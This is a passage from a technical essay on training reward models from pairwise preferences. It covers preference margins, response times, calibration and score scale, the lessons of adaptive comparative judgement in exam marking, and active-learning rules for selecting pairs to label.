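The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats $d_{\text{weak}}$ as a fixed number. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by ranking the weaker comparison the wrong way round. To keep training stable, Chittepu and colleagues also limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculate it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

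The experiments tested the idea on DPO, not on a separate reward model. The first used UltraFeedback's ratings to judge which of two response pairs had the stronger preference, with twice as many of these comparisons as response pairs. The comparisons were either drawn at random or chosen so that every response pair was the stronger one equally often. Random drawing favours wide pairs, because only the stronger pair in each comparison produces an update and a very close pair is rarely the stronger one.

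| Training method (Llama 3.2 3B) | Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback labels | Wins against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Margin from the ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Ratings as a multiplier | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Stronger preference, random comparisons | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Stronger preference, every pair equally often | 80.0% | 57.8% |

A separate reward model judged the wins. The version that used every pair equally often predicted far more labels correctly, mostly on close pairs, but it wrote worse responses than the version that favoured wide pairs. Overfitting to noisy labels, which Chittepu and colleagues suggest as the cause, can't fully explain this, because random noise in the training labels wouldn't help a model predict new ones. The labels on close pairs must have contained some regular pattern. It could have been a bias in the judge, such as one toward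 a certain style, that has little to do with quality.

In the second experiment, which was closer to real use, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger, starting from 5,000 response pairs. The model trained on these judgements won 65% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 58% for a model trained with margins from the ratings. But its accuracy on held-out labels was the same as ordinary DPO's, at 63%, and its RewardBench score was slightly lower. The evidence that these judgements improve a chatbot's writing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they would improve a reward model.

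### Hard pairs and mislabelled pairs

Some methods set the margin from the model's own scores, so they need no extra annotation. Two such methods from 2025 treat close pairs in opposite ways.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, call their method γ-PO. It subtracts a separate margin $\gamma_i$ for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-\gamma_i)$$

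Before each update, the method chooses the margins that minimize this same loss plus a penalty for making them too unequal. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most when the predicted gap is small, so close pairs get smaller margins than wide pairs. Sun, Wu and colleagues show that this resembles label smoothing that is stronger for close pairs. They regard a small predicted gap as a sign that the label is ambiguous or wrong.

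Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, give larger margins to similar responses with small predicted gaps, because they regard these pairs as difficult ones that the model has yet to learn. They calculate a difficulty for each combination of a preferred and a rejected response:

$$C = \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12\,(1-\sigma(d))$$

Here $S$ is the similarity of the two responses' embeddings, and the equal weights worked best. Two nearly identical solutions with a similarity of 0.95 and equal predicted scores have a difficulty of 0.73. A pair with a similarity of 0.3 and predicted scores that differ by 3 has a difficulty of 0.17. The margin is a weighted sum of these difficulties across the batch. Its weights come from optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost, so the margin also depends on how the preferred response compares with rejected responses to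 other prompts.

A small predicted gap can mean that two responses are close in quality or that the model hasn't yet learned the difference between them. The half-trained model from earlier scored A and C only 0.1 apart, although C is 2 logits better. Labels on that pair are right 88% of the time, and a margin of 1 raises the average push in the right direction from about 0.36 to 0.54. If the true gap were also 0.1 logits, labels would be right only 52% of the time, and the model's predicted gap would already be correct. The same margin would then raise the average push from zero to only 0.017, but it would raise the weight of each label, right or wrong, from 0.5 to about 0.7, so nearly all of the added force would be noise.

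Both papers report improvements over their baselines. Sun, Wu and colleagues added their method to SimPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed margin, and trained four language models. On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares answers with GPT-4's, win rates rose by 2 to 7 percentage points. They didn't train separate reward models.

With Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, Li and colleagues' method scored 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the plain loss and 66.1% for a fixed margin. However, they took the baseline results from an earlier paper, and Xie and colleagues got 72.3% from the plain loss with the same base model, twice as many pairs and a careful search for the best learning rate. Much of the 9.6-point lead over the plain loss may therefore come from a weak baseline.

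Li and colleagues also corrupted 20% of the labels, chosen at random, in a set of 20,000 pairs. Their method averaged 76.2% accuracy on three test sets, against 72.4% for the plain loss, so larger margins on close pairs didn't make it overly sensitive to these wrong labels. But annotators make more of their mistakes on close pairs, where extra weight does the most harm.

Neither kind of margin has much effect on the weight of a pair when the model confidently disagrees with its label. If the model scores the labeled winner 5 points below the other response, reducing the margin from 1 to 0 lowers the weight only from 0.998 to 0.993.

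Whether close pairs are worth learning from depends on who labelled them. Kim and colleagues dropped pairs with small rating differences before DPO training. This raised the MT-bench score from 6.49 to as much as 7.08 when the ratings came from Reddit votes, but lowered it from 7.40 to around 7 when they came from GPT-4. A developer who can't tell whether to keep close pairs could collect several votes on a sample of the pairs with small predicted gaps. Consistent votes would suggest that the pairs are hard, while split votes would suggest true near-ties or annotators who want different things.

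### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take can indicate the size of a gap at almost no cost. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. In the version used by *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), a person's evidence drifts randomly up and down, with an average speed $u$ equal to the difference in value between the options. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a barrier at $+a$ or $-a$. The probability of choosing the better option is $\sigma(2au)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a gap of $d=2au$ logits. The average decision time is

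$$a^2\,\frac{\tanh(d/2)}{d/2}$$

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives formulas for the precision of estimates with and without decision times. The last column of the table uses these formulas to compare the two precisions for repeated judgements of one pair.

| Gap (logits) | Preference rate | Average decision time, compared with a tie | Labels without times worth one label with a time |
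|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 98% | 1.04 |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 95% | 60% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 15 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 1,100 |

Decision times add almost no information for close pairs, because they hardly change near a tie. They help more with wide pairs. As the gap grows from 5 to 10 logits, the choice stays nearly certain, but the decision time halves. Using decision times reduces the number of labels on A and D needed to match the information in one label on a tie from 38 to two or three.

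Sawarni and colleagues turn this into a training loss. If a choice counts as $Y=+1$ or $-1$ and the barrier is 1, the difference in value equals the average choice divided by the average decision time. Their loss adds a correction to $(Y-r\,t)^2$, where $r$ is the predicted difference in reward and $t$ is the estimated average time, because errors in $t$ would otherwise distort $r$. The correction makes small errors in $t$ matter much less. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, the variance of the estimate grows linearly with the size of the rewards, rather than exponentially as it does with choices alone.

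The 2024 paper tested a related method on three datasets of human choices with recorded response times. It fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated further choices from the fitted model. The method made consistently fewer mistakes in finding the person's favourite option when it used response times. Methods that concentrated on close comparisons did worse, partly because people take longer over them, so a fixed amount of time yields fewer answers. Because the simulated people followed the model exactly, these results can't show how well the method works when real people deviate from the model.

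Response times are harder to interpret for long texts because they include reading time, so a slow reader with a strong preference can look like a fast reader with a weak one. *ResponseRank* partly deals with this by comparing times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger gaps for the faster ones. With simulated times, it matched the plain loss using 61% to 83% of the data. On real annotations of chatbot responses, times worked poorly. The 2024 paper also lists distraction among crowd workers as a limitation.

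Decision times could help distinguish a close pair from one that divides the judges, which choices alone can't do. In an earlier example, 70% of judges preferred A by 3 logits and 30% preferred B by 3 logits, so their combined choices looked like those for a close pair with a gap of 0.76 logits. If every judge saw a gap that small, decisions would take about 95% as long as on a tie. In the divided group they would take only 60% as long, because every judge finds the choice easy.

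Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that researchers can recover the average preference, which is 1.2 logits in this example, from choices and response times together, even if each anonymous annotator judges only one pair. Their proof assumes that all annotators have the same barrier, meaning that they are equally cautious. They tested the method on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, but not yet on chatbot responses. They note that standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times. Collecting them may take little effort, since *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that researchers can recover them from time stamps even in experiments designed for other purposes.

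## Whether score differences match real preference rates

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still be badly wrong about how strongly people prefer one to another. Suppose it scores D 10 points above A. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that judges will choose A about once in 22,000 comparisons. In the running example, where the true gap is 5 logits, they choose it about 7 times in 1,000. Errors of this kind depend heavily on how far apart the responses in the training pairs are.

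### Calibration and ranking accuracy

A reward model is calibrated if, at every preference rate it predicts, judges prefer the predicted winner at that same rate. For example, judges would prefer the predicted winner in 75% of the pairs for which the model predicts a 75% preference. Ranking accuracy, a simpler measure, is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score.

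A reward model can rank responses correctly without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. If a model doubles every true score, it ranks A, B, C and D perfectly, but it predicts a 73% preference for B over A when the real rate is 62%, and 98% for C over A when the real rate is 88%. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. If we shuffle the order of the responses in each pair, judges will pick the first one half the time, so this model is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking.

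Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the responses' scores. Sun and colleagues use this to justify an alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response will win its comparison, without showing it the opponent, and use the predicted log-odds as the score. If each response in the running example was compared with the other three equally often, the ideal classifier would give A, B, C and D scores of −1.6, −1.0, 0.3 and 3.8. These scores are in the right order, but the gap between C and D is 3.5 instead of 3, and it would change if the opponents changed.

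Comparing average scores depends on the size of the differences between responses as well as their order. Suppose one version of a chatbot always gives answers as good as C, and another gives answers like A half the time and like D the other half. With the true scores, the first averages 2 and the second 2.5. A reward model that scored D at 3.5 instead of 5 would still rank all four responses correctly, but it would give the second version an average of 1.75 and wrongly favour the first.

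Reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, because the score difference divided by the penalty strength $\beta$ determines how far the language model shifts towards the better response. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error can therefore unknowingly correct for scores that are all off by the same factor, but no choice of $\beta$ can correct the scores if some gaps are shrunk more than others.

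### Scores that grow without limit

Suppose every training pair is as far apart as A and D, and every label is correct. Once the reward model ranks all the pairs correctly, it can always lower its loss further by scaling up all its scores. The loss for a pair is 0.0067 at a predicted gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows, so no finite scores fit the data best. Statisticians call such data separable.

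In practice, the scale depends on when training stops. If training moves the gap in small steps proportional to the loss's slope, getting from 0 to 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as getting from 0 to 5. A developer can therefore learn something about the length of training and the learning rate from a gap of 6, but very little about the judges.

When the labels for a pair never disagree, a penalty on large scores keeps the fitted score gap finite, but the penalty's weight then determines the size of the gap. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, add the average squared score to the loss. If the pair's scores are equally far above and below zero, a penalty weight of 0.01 gives a gap of 3.9 and a weight of 0.001 gives a gap of 5.8, whether the true gap is 5 logits or 50.

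The same thing can happen in DPO. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 warning by Azar and colleagues that the method could overfit when the preferences in the data are deterministic. An unlimited gap in DPO's implicit reward drives the rejected response's probability towards zero however large $\beta$ is, so the penalty no longer keeps the language model near its starting point.

Close pairs keep score differences in line with real preference rates, provided the model is trained on enough similar pairs and doesn't memorize each label separately. If 62 out of 100 labels favour responses like B over responses like A, the loss is lowest when B scores 0.49 higher than A.

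If training stretches all the scores by the same factor, a developer can also correct this afterward by dividing every score by the number that makes the predicted preference rates best fit a fresh set of labels. Those labels need to include some close pairs. If they all come from wide pairs and contain no mistakes, the fit keeps improving as the divisor approaches zero, and the scores again grow without limit.

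### Small errors in probability

Even with plenty of labels, a reward model estimates preference rates with some error. Sun and colleagues work out what this does to the scores. If $p$ is the true preference rate and $\hat p$ is the predicted one, the error in the score gap is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt{p}+\sqrt{\hat p}}{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}$$

where $\tilde p$ is some value between $p$ and $\hat p$. The constant shrinks as the number of labels grows. The numerator is never more than 2, so almost all the variation comes from the denominator, which is the slope of the logistic curve. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small vertical error becomes a large horizontal one.

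The table shows the score gap a model would produce if its predicted preference rate were half a percentage point too low or too high.

| True gap (logits) | True preference rate | Half a point too low | Half a point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.95 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.89 | 3.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.44 | 6.38 |

The error is hardly visible for A and B, but it spans almost 2 logits for A and D. That larger error is also lopsided, because the curve keeps flattening as the gap grows.

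Sun and colleagues conclude that the responses in a pair should be relatively close in reward, but they also advise comparing responses to different prompts, which widens the reward gap to get cleaner labels. Cleaner labels help a reward model rank responses in the right order, which Sun and colleagues consider enough for most uses. Closer pairs help with the scale of the score differences.

### Five careless labels in a hundred

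Lapses shrink wide gaps much more than close ones, and collecting more labels doesn't help. Suppose judges choose at random on 5% of comparisons and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry curve. They should prefer D to A 99.33% of the time. The observed rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.9933 + 0.025 = 0.9686$$

The odds are now about 31 to 1 instead of 148 to 1, and the logarithm of 31 is 3.4. The same calculation for all six pairs gives:

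| Pair | True gap (logits) | Apparent gap with 5% lapses | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.47 | 95% |
| B and C | 1.5 | 1.40 | 93% |
| A and C | 2 | 1.83 | 91% |
| C and D | 3 | 2.59 | 86% |
| B and D | 4.5 | 3.30 | 73% |
| A and D | 5 | 3.43 | 69% |

No pair can appear more than 3.66 logits apart, because the preference rate can't rise above 97.5%.

The apparent gaps also don't add up. The gap from A to C is 1.83 and the gap from C to D is 2.59, which makes 4.42, but a direct comparison of A and D gives 3.43. A reward model has to give each response one score, so even with identical judges, its scale depends on which pairs the developer chose. If the labels compare only neighbours (A with B, B with C, C with D), the model will put D 4.5 logits above A. If they cover all six pairs equally, the gap will be 4.0, and if they compare every response only with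 A, it will be 3.4.

The last of these designs is bad enough to reverse the choice between the two chatbots. D scores 3.43, but the version that alternates between A and D averages 1.72, which is below C's score of 1.83.

An ordinary calibration check may miss the problem. If the same careless judges label the test pairs, they will also prefer D to A 96.9% of the time, as the model predicts. The model's scores then match the judges' choices but still understate how much better D is. A check that covers pairs of many different widths is more likely to catch the problem, because no set of scores fits them all.

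We could put the lapse rate into the loss, as psychologists do when they fit a psychometric function, but the estimated gap for a wide pair is very sensitive to the rate we assume. If the true rate is 5%, a model that assumes 4% will estimate the gap between A and D as 4.4 logits, and one that assumes 6% will estimate it as 6.5. Both models will estimate the gap between A and B as 0.5, to within 0.01.

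### Judges that never change their answer

A language model judge with its randomness switched off gives the same verdict every time it sees a pair in the same layout. If it prefers B to A and D to A, asking it about each pair a thousand times produces a thousand identical labels. Its labels therefore rank the responses but contain no information about preference rates.

In Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, every annotator is also deterministic. Each has a private bias about each response and always picks whichever seems better after adding that bias. The randomness comes from drawing a different annotator each time. A developer who sends every pair to one deterministic model loses that randomness, because the same annotator judges every pair and its biases never average out.

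The scale of the trained scores will instead depend on how well the reward model can predict the judge's verdicts. If it can reproduce all of them, the scores grow without limit. But suppose it can't follow mathematical proofs and predicts the judge's verdicts on them from their style, correctly 70% of the time. It will learn typical gaps of about 0.85 logits for those pairs, even if the judge always gives the same verdict on a given pair and 99% of mathematicians would agree with it.

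To turn a judge's ratings into soft labels, someone has to choose how quickly the label approaches certainty as the difference in ratings grows. The labels will match people's preference rates only if that setting is fitted to people's choices. Several votes on each of a few hundred pairs would be enough for a rough estimate, provided the better response isn't obvious in every pair.

### What happened in educational assessment

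Examiners have tried close pairing on a large scale, and the resulting scores were too spread out. In adaptive comparative judgement, teachers or examiners compare two pieces of student work at a time. A computer fits Bradley-Terry scores to their choices, then pairs pieces with close current scores for the next comparison.

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) is an account of the method by a leader of the project that developed it. In the project's main trial, 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. The first round paired portfolios at random, and the next three paired portfolios with equal numbers of wins. Later rounds aimed for pairs 0.67 logits apart. At that distance, one portfolio has 2-to-1 odds of winning, and a label carries about 90% of the information it would carry for an evenly matched pair.

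The trial reported a scale separation reliability of 0.95, which is very high for this kind of work. This statistic estimates the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences instead of error. The portfolios' scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 logits and a typical error of 0.67, and $1 - 0.67^2/3^2$ is 0.95. The formula doesn't correct for any artificial inflation of the spread. If half of the spread were an artefact, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 logits and the same calculation would give 0.80.

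*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing could produce reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data.

For example, suppose judges toss coins to choose between 16 equally good essays, and each round pairs essays that have the same number of wins. After four rounds, exactly one essay has won every time. Its last opponent had also won three in a row, so under the Bradley-Terry model the final win counts as evidence of exceptional quality. With random pairing, an essay could also win four times by luck, but its opponents would have ordinary records, so its wins would count as weaker evidence.

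Hamilton and Tawn (2024) formalize this explanation in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*. A given set of labels produces the same estimates regardless of how the pairs were chosen. But adaptive pairing makes misleading sets of labels more likely, because it keeps matching apparently strong items with each other and one of them has to win.

Alastair Pollitt, who had proposed the method, objected that the simulations didn't resemble real assessments. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello responded with an experiment on 150 English essays by 16-year-olds, published in 2019. One group of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, and another judged random pairs of the same essays. Each essay appeared in 13 or 14 comparisons per group. The published scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 logits with adaptive pairing, 1.77 with random pairing and 1.52 for the combined data. An essay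 one standard deviation above average should beat an average essay 99% of the time according to the adaptive scores, but 82% of the time according to the combined scores.

Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed these data with several corrections that pull extreme scores inwards.

| Correction | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | No finite estimate | 1.52 |
| Based on each essay's share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
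| Based on gaps between essays | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Based on gaps between essays, stronger | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The figures are standard deviations in logits. Random pairing has no finite estimate without a correction because some essays won or lost every comparison. The same problem makes scores unlimited when data is separable.

The usual correction in this field is based on wins. It barely helps with adaptive pairs, because a strong essay that always meets strong opponents wins an ordinary share of its comparisons. The correction based on score gaps acts as if each essay had also won a small fraction of a comparison against every other essay, which directly discourages large gaps. It works much better, but a correction strong enough for adaptive pairs shrinks the scores from random pairs too much.

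Hamilton and Tawn prefer to estimate the distortion directly. They fit the scores, simulate 40 new assessments from them with the same pairing rule, measure how much the new estimates differ from the scores that generated them, and subtract that difference from the fitted scores. In simulations with 100 items, this removed nearly all the bias. The method requires knowing exactly how the computer chose the pairs, and they couldn't apply it to the real essays because the details of the pairing algorithm were unavailable. Anyone who selects training pairs adaptively for a reward model would therefore benefit from recording the selection rule.

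The assessment companies took the criticism seriously. No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating adaptive pairing of its own. Digital Assess, which ran the original software, had already found that when two teams of judges ranked the same essays, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.64, despite a reported reliability of 0.95. Its researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, ran simulations and in 2018 recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 logits instead of 0.67, with at least 12 to 15 rounds of judging before trusting the reliability figure. The wider gap reduces bias but is less efficient, because a 1.5-logit pair provides about a third less information than a 0.67-logit pair.

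Kimbell reports that Bramley found a gap of 1.5 logits sensible but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower. In Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulations, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability 10 rounds sooner than random pairing when judges could discriminate well, but mainly inflated the reliability statistic when they couldn't.

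The company RM later bought the software and adopted the wider gaps. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* accepts that the original concern was justified and cites a 2025 study by Wang and Zheng, which found high reliability figures on the new system alongside strong agreement between separate halves of the data. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* advises customers to aim for a reliability of 0.8 instead of 0.7 in important assessments, partly to allow for any remaining inflation. Both are a vendor's accounts of its own product. The agreement between halves is good evidence about the ranking, but it can't show that the spread is right, because two scales both stretched threefold still agree perfectly.

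Statisticians are still working on adaptive pairing. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment*, from the English exam board AQA, uses a D-optimal design to choose pairs instead of matching items with close scores. In simulations, this method gave results similar to those from comparing every possible pair, with far fewer comparisons.

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, estimate a probability distribution for each item's quality instead of a single value. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values under adaptive pairing if some pairs are picked at random. Their new reliability measure compares the spread of the items' average estimates with the remaining uncertainty, and in simulations it rose along with ranking accuracy.

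In the same study, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking when the other judgements were moderately noisy. It would severely compress the scale, though. With 30% random choices, no preference rate can exceed 85%, so a fit that ignores the random choices would show even the pair with the largest difference as at most 1.7 logits apart.

A reward model doesn't estimate each response's score separately, so one lucky win matters less than it does when essays are compared in an exam. I would still expect score differences to be somewhat exaggerated when the model's own scores decide which pairs to label. A developer could check this by labeling a modest number of random pairs and seeing whether the predicted preference rates hold for them.

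### Errors among the best responses

Developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses that differ widely in quality, then use it to choose between responses that are close in quality. Suppose the quality of a model's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 logits. Two random responses differ by 2.3 logits on average. The best and worst of 64 responses differ by about 9 logits, while the best and second-best, which the reward model has to distinguish in best-of-N sampling, differ by about 0.8.

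A reward model can be perfectly calibrated on its training pairs and still predict the wrong preference rates on other pairs. Suppose accuracy and clarity are each worth 1 logit per point, and in every training pair one response is 3 points better on both. The true gap is 6 logits. A model that assigns 2 logits per point to accuracy and none to clarity also predicts 6, so the training data can't reveal its error. But if one strong response is 3 points more accurate and another is 3 points clearer, judges split evenly, while the model predicts a 99.8% preference for the more accurate one.

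A single accuracy or calibration figure for a whole test set can hide mismatches between predicted and observed preference rates. A developer can check for them by grouping held-out pairs by predicted gap, and separately by how good the responses are, then comparing the two rates within each group. One label per pair is enough, because the comparison uses only group averages. With 400 labels in a group, an observed rate near 62% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, small enough to distinguish it easily from 73%. Grouping by predicted gap alone isn't enough, because a group with a predicted rate of 75% could match that rate on average even if judges split evenly on half its pairs and all preferred the higher-scored response on the other half.

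Wen and colleagues tested whether errors on different kinds of responses have different consequences. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated one model at a time as the true reward and the others as imperfect copies of it. Language models optimized against copies of similar accuracy could end up with quite different true rewards. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the resulting true reward was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

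Which pairs best predicted success also depended on the method. Pairs of a middling response and a poor one were the best predictors for best-of-N sampling, while pairs of a top response and a middling one were best for reinforcement learning, which Wen and colleagues ran without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They attribute this to reinforcement learning optimizing more strongly and producing more high-ranking responses, so that mistakes among those responses do more harm. Random flipping spreads errors evenly over close and wide pairs, whereas real annotators make more errors on close ones, so the experiment probably understates how much worse a reward model does on close pairs.

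*Chasing the Tail* (2025) measured accuracy among good responses directly. Its rewards came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a language model to check, rather than from scores learned with the Bradley-Terry loss. On 1,000 prompts, rubrics written from the prompt alone agreed with the reference judge on 40.3% of pairs of high-reward responses. Refining the rubrics with example responses raised this to between 42.2% and 49.2%. Two good responses can satisfy the same criteria and tie, so agreement below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the rubrics were worse than a coin flip. But a tie still gives reinforcement learning no signal favoring the better response.

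Comparing pairs of "great" responses improved rubric accuracy most among high-reward responses, while comparing pairs of "good" responses helped more among low-reward ones. The rubrics that were most accurate on high-reward responses also produced the best language models after reinforcement learning. This is a reason for developers improving a strong model to spend some of their labelling budget on pairs in which both responses are already good, even though judges will make more mistakes on them.

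## Rules for choosing which pairs to label

Nobody knows the true gap between two responses until judges have labelled the pair, so a developer who wants pairs with a particular gap has to look for them with the current reward model. In active learning, the usual procedure, the developer trains a reward model on a small set of labelled pairs, uses it to score a large pool of unlabelled pairs, sends the highest-scoring pairs to the judges, retrains on all the labels so far, and repeats.

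Shen and colleagues ran this loop with 500 random prompts a round and ten responses to each prompt. Ten responses form 45 pairs, which makes 22,500 possible comparisons a round. They drew 20,000 of these at random, and a selection rule picked between 125 and 1,000 of them to label. The reward model was a small network with fixed embeddings as input, so retraining it on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes.

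### Rules that use only the predicted gap

Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose predicted preference rate $\hat p$ is nearest to 50%. It scores each pair by the entropy of its label,

$$H(\hat p) = -\hat p\log_2\hat p-(1-\hat p)\log_2(1-\hat p)$$

which is 1 bit at a predicted tie and 0.06 bits at a predicted gap of 5 logits. Maximum-difference selection does the opposite and picks the pairs with the largest $|\hat r_1-\hat r_2|$, where $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the predicted scores. It makes some sense for a developer who mainly wants to find excellent responses, because these tend to appear in the pairs with the largest predicted difference.

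The table applies both rules to the running example, once with correct scores and once with the scores of the half-trained model from earlier.

| Scores for A, B, C and D | Nearest to 50% | Largest predicted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 2, 5 (correct) | A and B | A and D |
| 1.0, 0.6, 1.1, 2.0 (half-trained) | A and C | B and D |

With the half-trained model, both choices are useful. A and C are actually 2 logits apart, and the model predicts that judges prefer D to B 80% of the time, when the real rate is 98.9%. Once the scores are correct, a label on A and D teaches the model almost nothing.

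Judges will always split about 62–38 over A and B, so entropy sampling keeps choosing pairs like them even after the model has learned to predict that split accurately. Entropy doesn't separate uncertainty due to noisy judgements, which remains however much data the developer collects, from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. Gleave and Irving (2022) draw this distinction in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*.

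### Disagreement between models

One way to separate them is to train several reward models that all fit the labels so far but start from different random weights or see different samples of the data. If model $k$ predicts a preference rate of $p_k$, and the average over $K$ models is $\bar p$, the expected information from a label is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

Suppose all the models predict 50% for a pair. Both terms are then 1 bit, so the label gives no information about which model is right. Now suppose half the models predict 95% and half predict 5%. The average is still 50%, but the individual predictions are fairly confident, so the label gives 0.71 bits of information on average and will be strong evidence against half the models. Entropy sampling would score the two pairs the same because it uses only the average prediction.

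Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used the same formula for robots that learn what their users want. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to suit the user. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would rule out half the possibilities if the user could tell the two speeds apart, but they can't. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 also divides the possibilities at 5, and most people could answer it easily.

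Volume removal, a popular method at the time, chose the question expected to rule out the most possible reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical options get the highest possible score under this method. The information formula subtracts the person's own uncertainty when answering from the robot's uncertainty about the answer, so it gives identical options a score of zero and favors questions that the robot can't predict but the person finds easy.

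An easy question of this kind has a wide true gap but a predicted gap near zero. The plausible reward functions each score one option much higher than the other, but they don't all favor the same option.

In simulations of four tasks, the information formula led to faster learning than volume removal, and simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot, asking each person 15 questions from each method. People found the information-based questions easier in every task. They compared the robot's learned behaviour in two tasks, and in both they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-based questions. The method can include a penalty for each question, such as for the user's time, and it stops when no remaining question is informative enough to outweigh its penalty.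 It relies on an accurate model of how people choose, so lapses or shared biases could lead to errors.

### Adding the content of the responses

A rule can also look at which features differ between two responses. Suppose accuracy and clarity are each worth 1 logit per point, and the four responses have these features:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
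| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Let $x_i$ again be the list of feature differences in pair $i$, which in a real reward model come from its last layer. D-optimal selection chooses the batch of pairs with the largest value of

$$\left|\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top\right|$$

where the bars stand for the determinant. This is the Fisher information from earlier, with predicted preference rates in place of the true ones. Leaving out the factor $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ gives a rule based on feature spread alone, which ignores how predictable each label is.

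Suppose the model's scores are correct and we can choose two pairs to label repeatedly. The last column shows how many labels each choice of two pairs needs to match the joint precision of the D-optimal pairs.

| Rule | Pairs chosen | Gaps (logits) | Labels needed, relative to D-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | B and C, C and D | 1.5 and 3 | 1 |
| Feature spread alone | B and C, A and D | 1.5 and 5 | 2.3 |
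| Nearest to 50% | A and B, B and C | 0.5 and 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Largest predicted difference | A and D, B and D | 5 and 4.5 | About 100 |

Entropy sampling uses half its labels on A and B, which differ by only half a point of clarity. Maximum-difference selection does far worse, because its labels are nearly certain in advance and the two responses it compares with D are almost the same as each other. Selecting for feature spread alone finds pairs with large and varied differences, but one of them is A and D, whose label is certain in advance.

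A real reward model has many more features, and a developer can't try every way of picking 500 pairs from 20,000. Shen and colleagues therefore use an approximation that scores each pair separately. For D-optimal selection it amounts to ranking the pairs by

$$\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\;x_i^\top M^{-1}x_i$$

where $M$ is the information in the whole pool. A pair scores highly if its label is uncertain and its feature differences are large in a direction that is rare in the pool. Because the approximation ignores overlap within a batch, it can pick several near-copies of the same useful pair.

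### The test of eight rules

Shen and colleagues compared the four rules in the table with random choice and three other rules. The first is a version of D-optimal selection that accounts for the labels already collected. The second, BatchBALD, applies the disagreement formula to whole batches. The third, the coreset method, chooses a small set of pairs intended to train nearly the same model as the whole pool would.

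The researchers used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets and responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each, and the test data had 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each. Existing reward models supplied both the labels and the measure of true quality. The researchers checked how well each new reward model ranked the 500 responses to a test prompt and how good its top choice was. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

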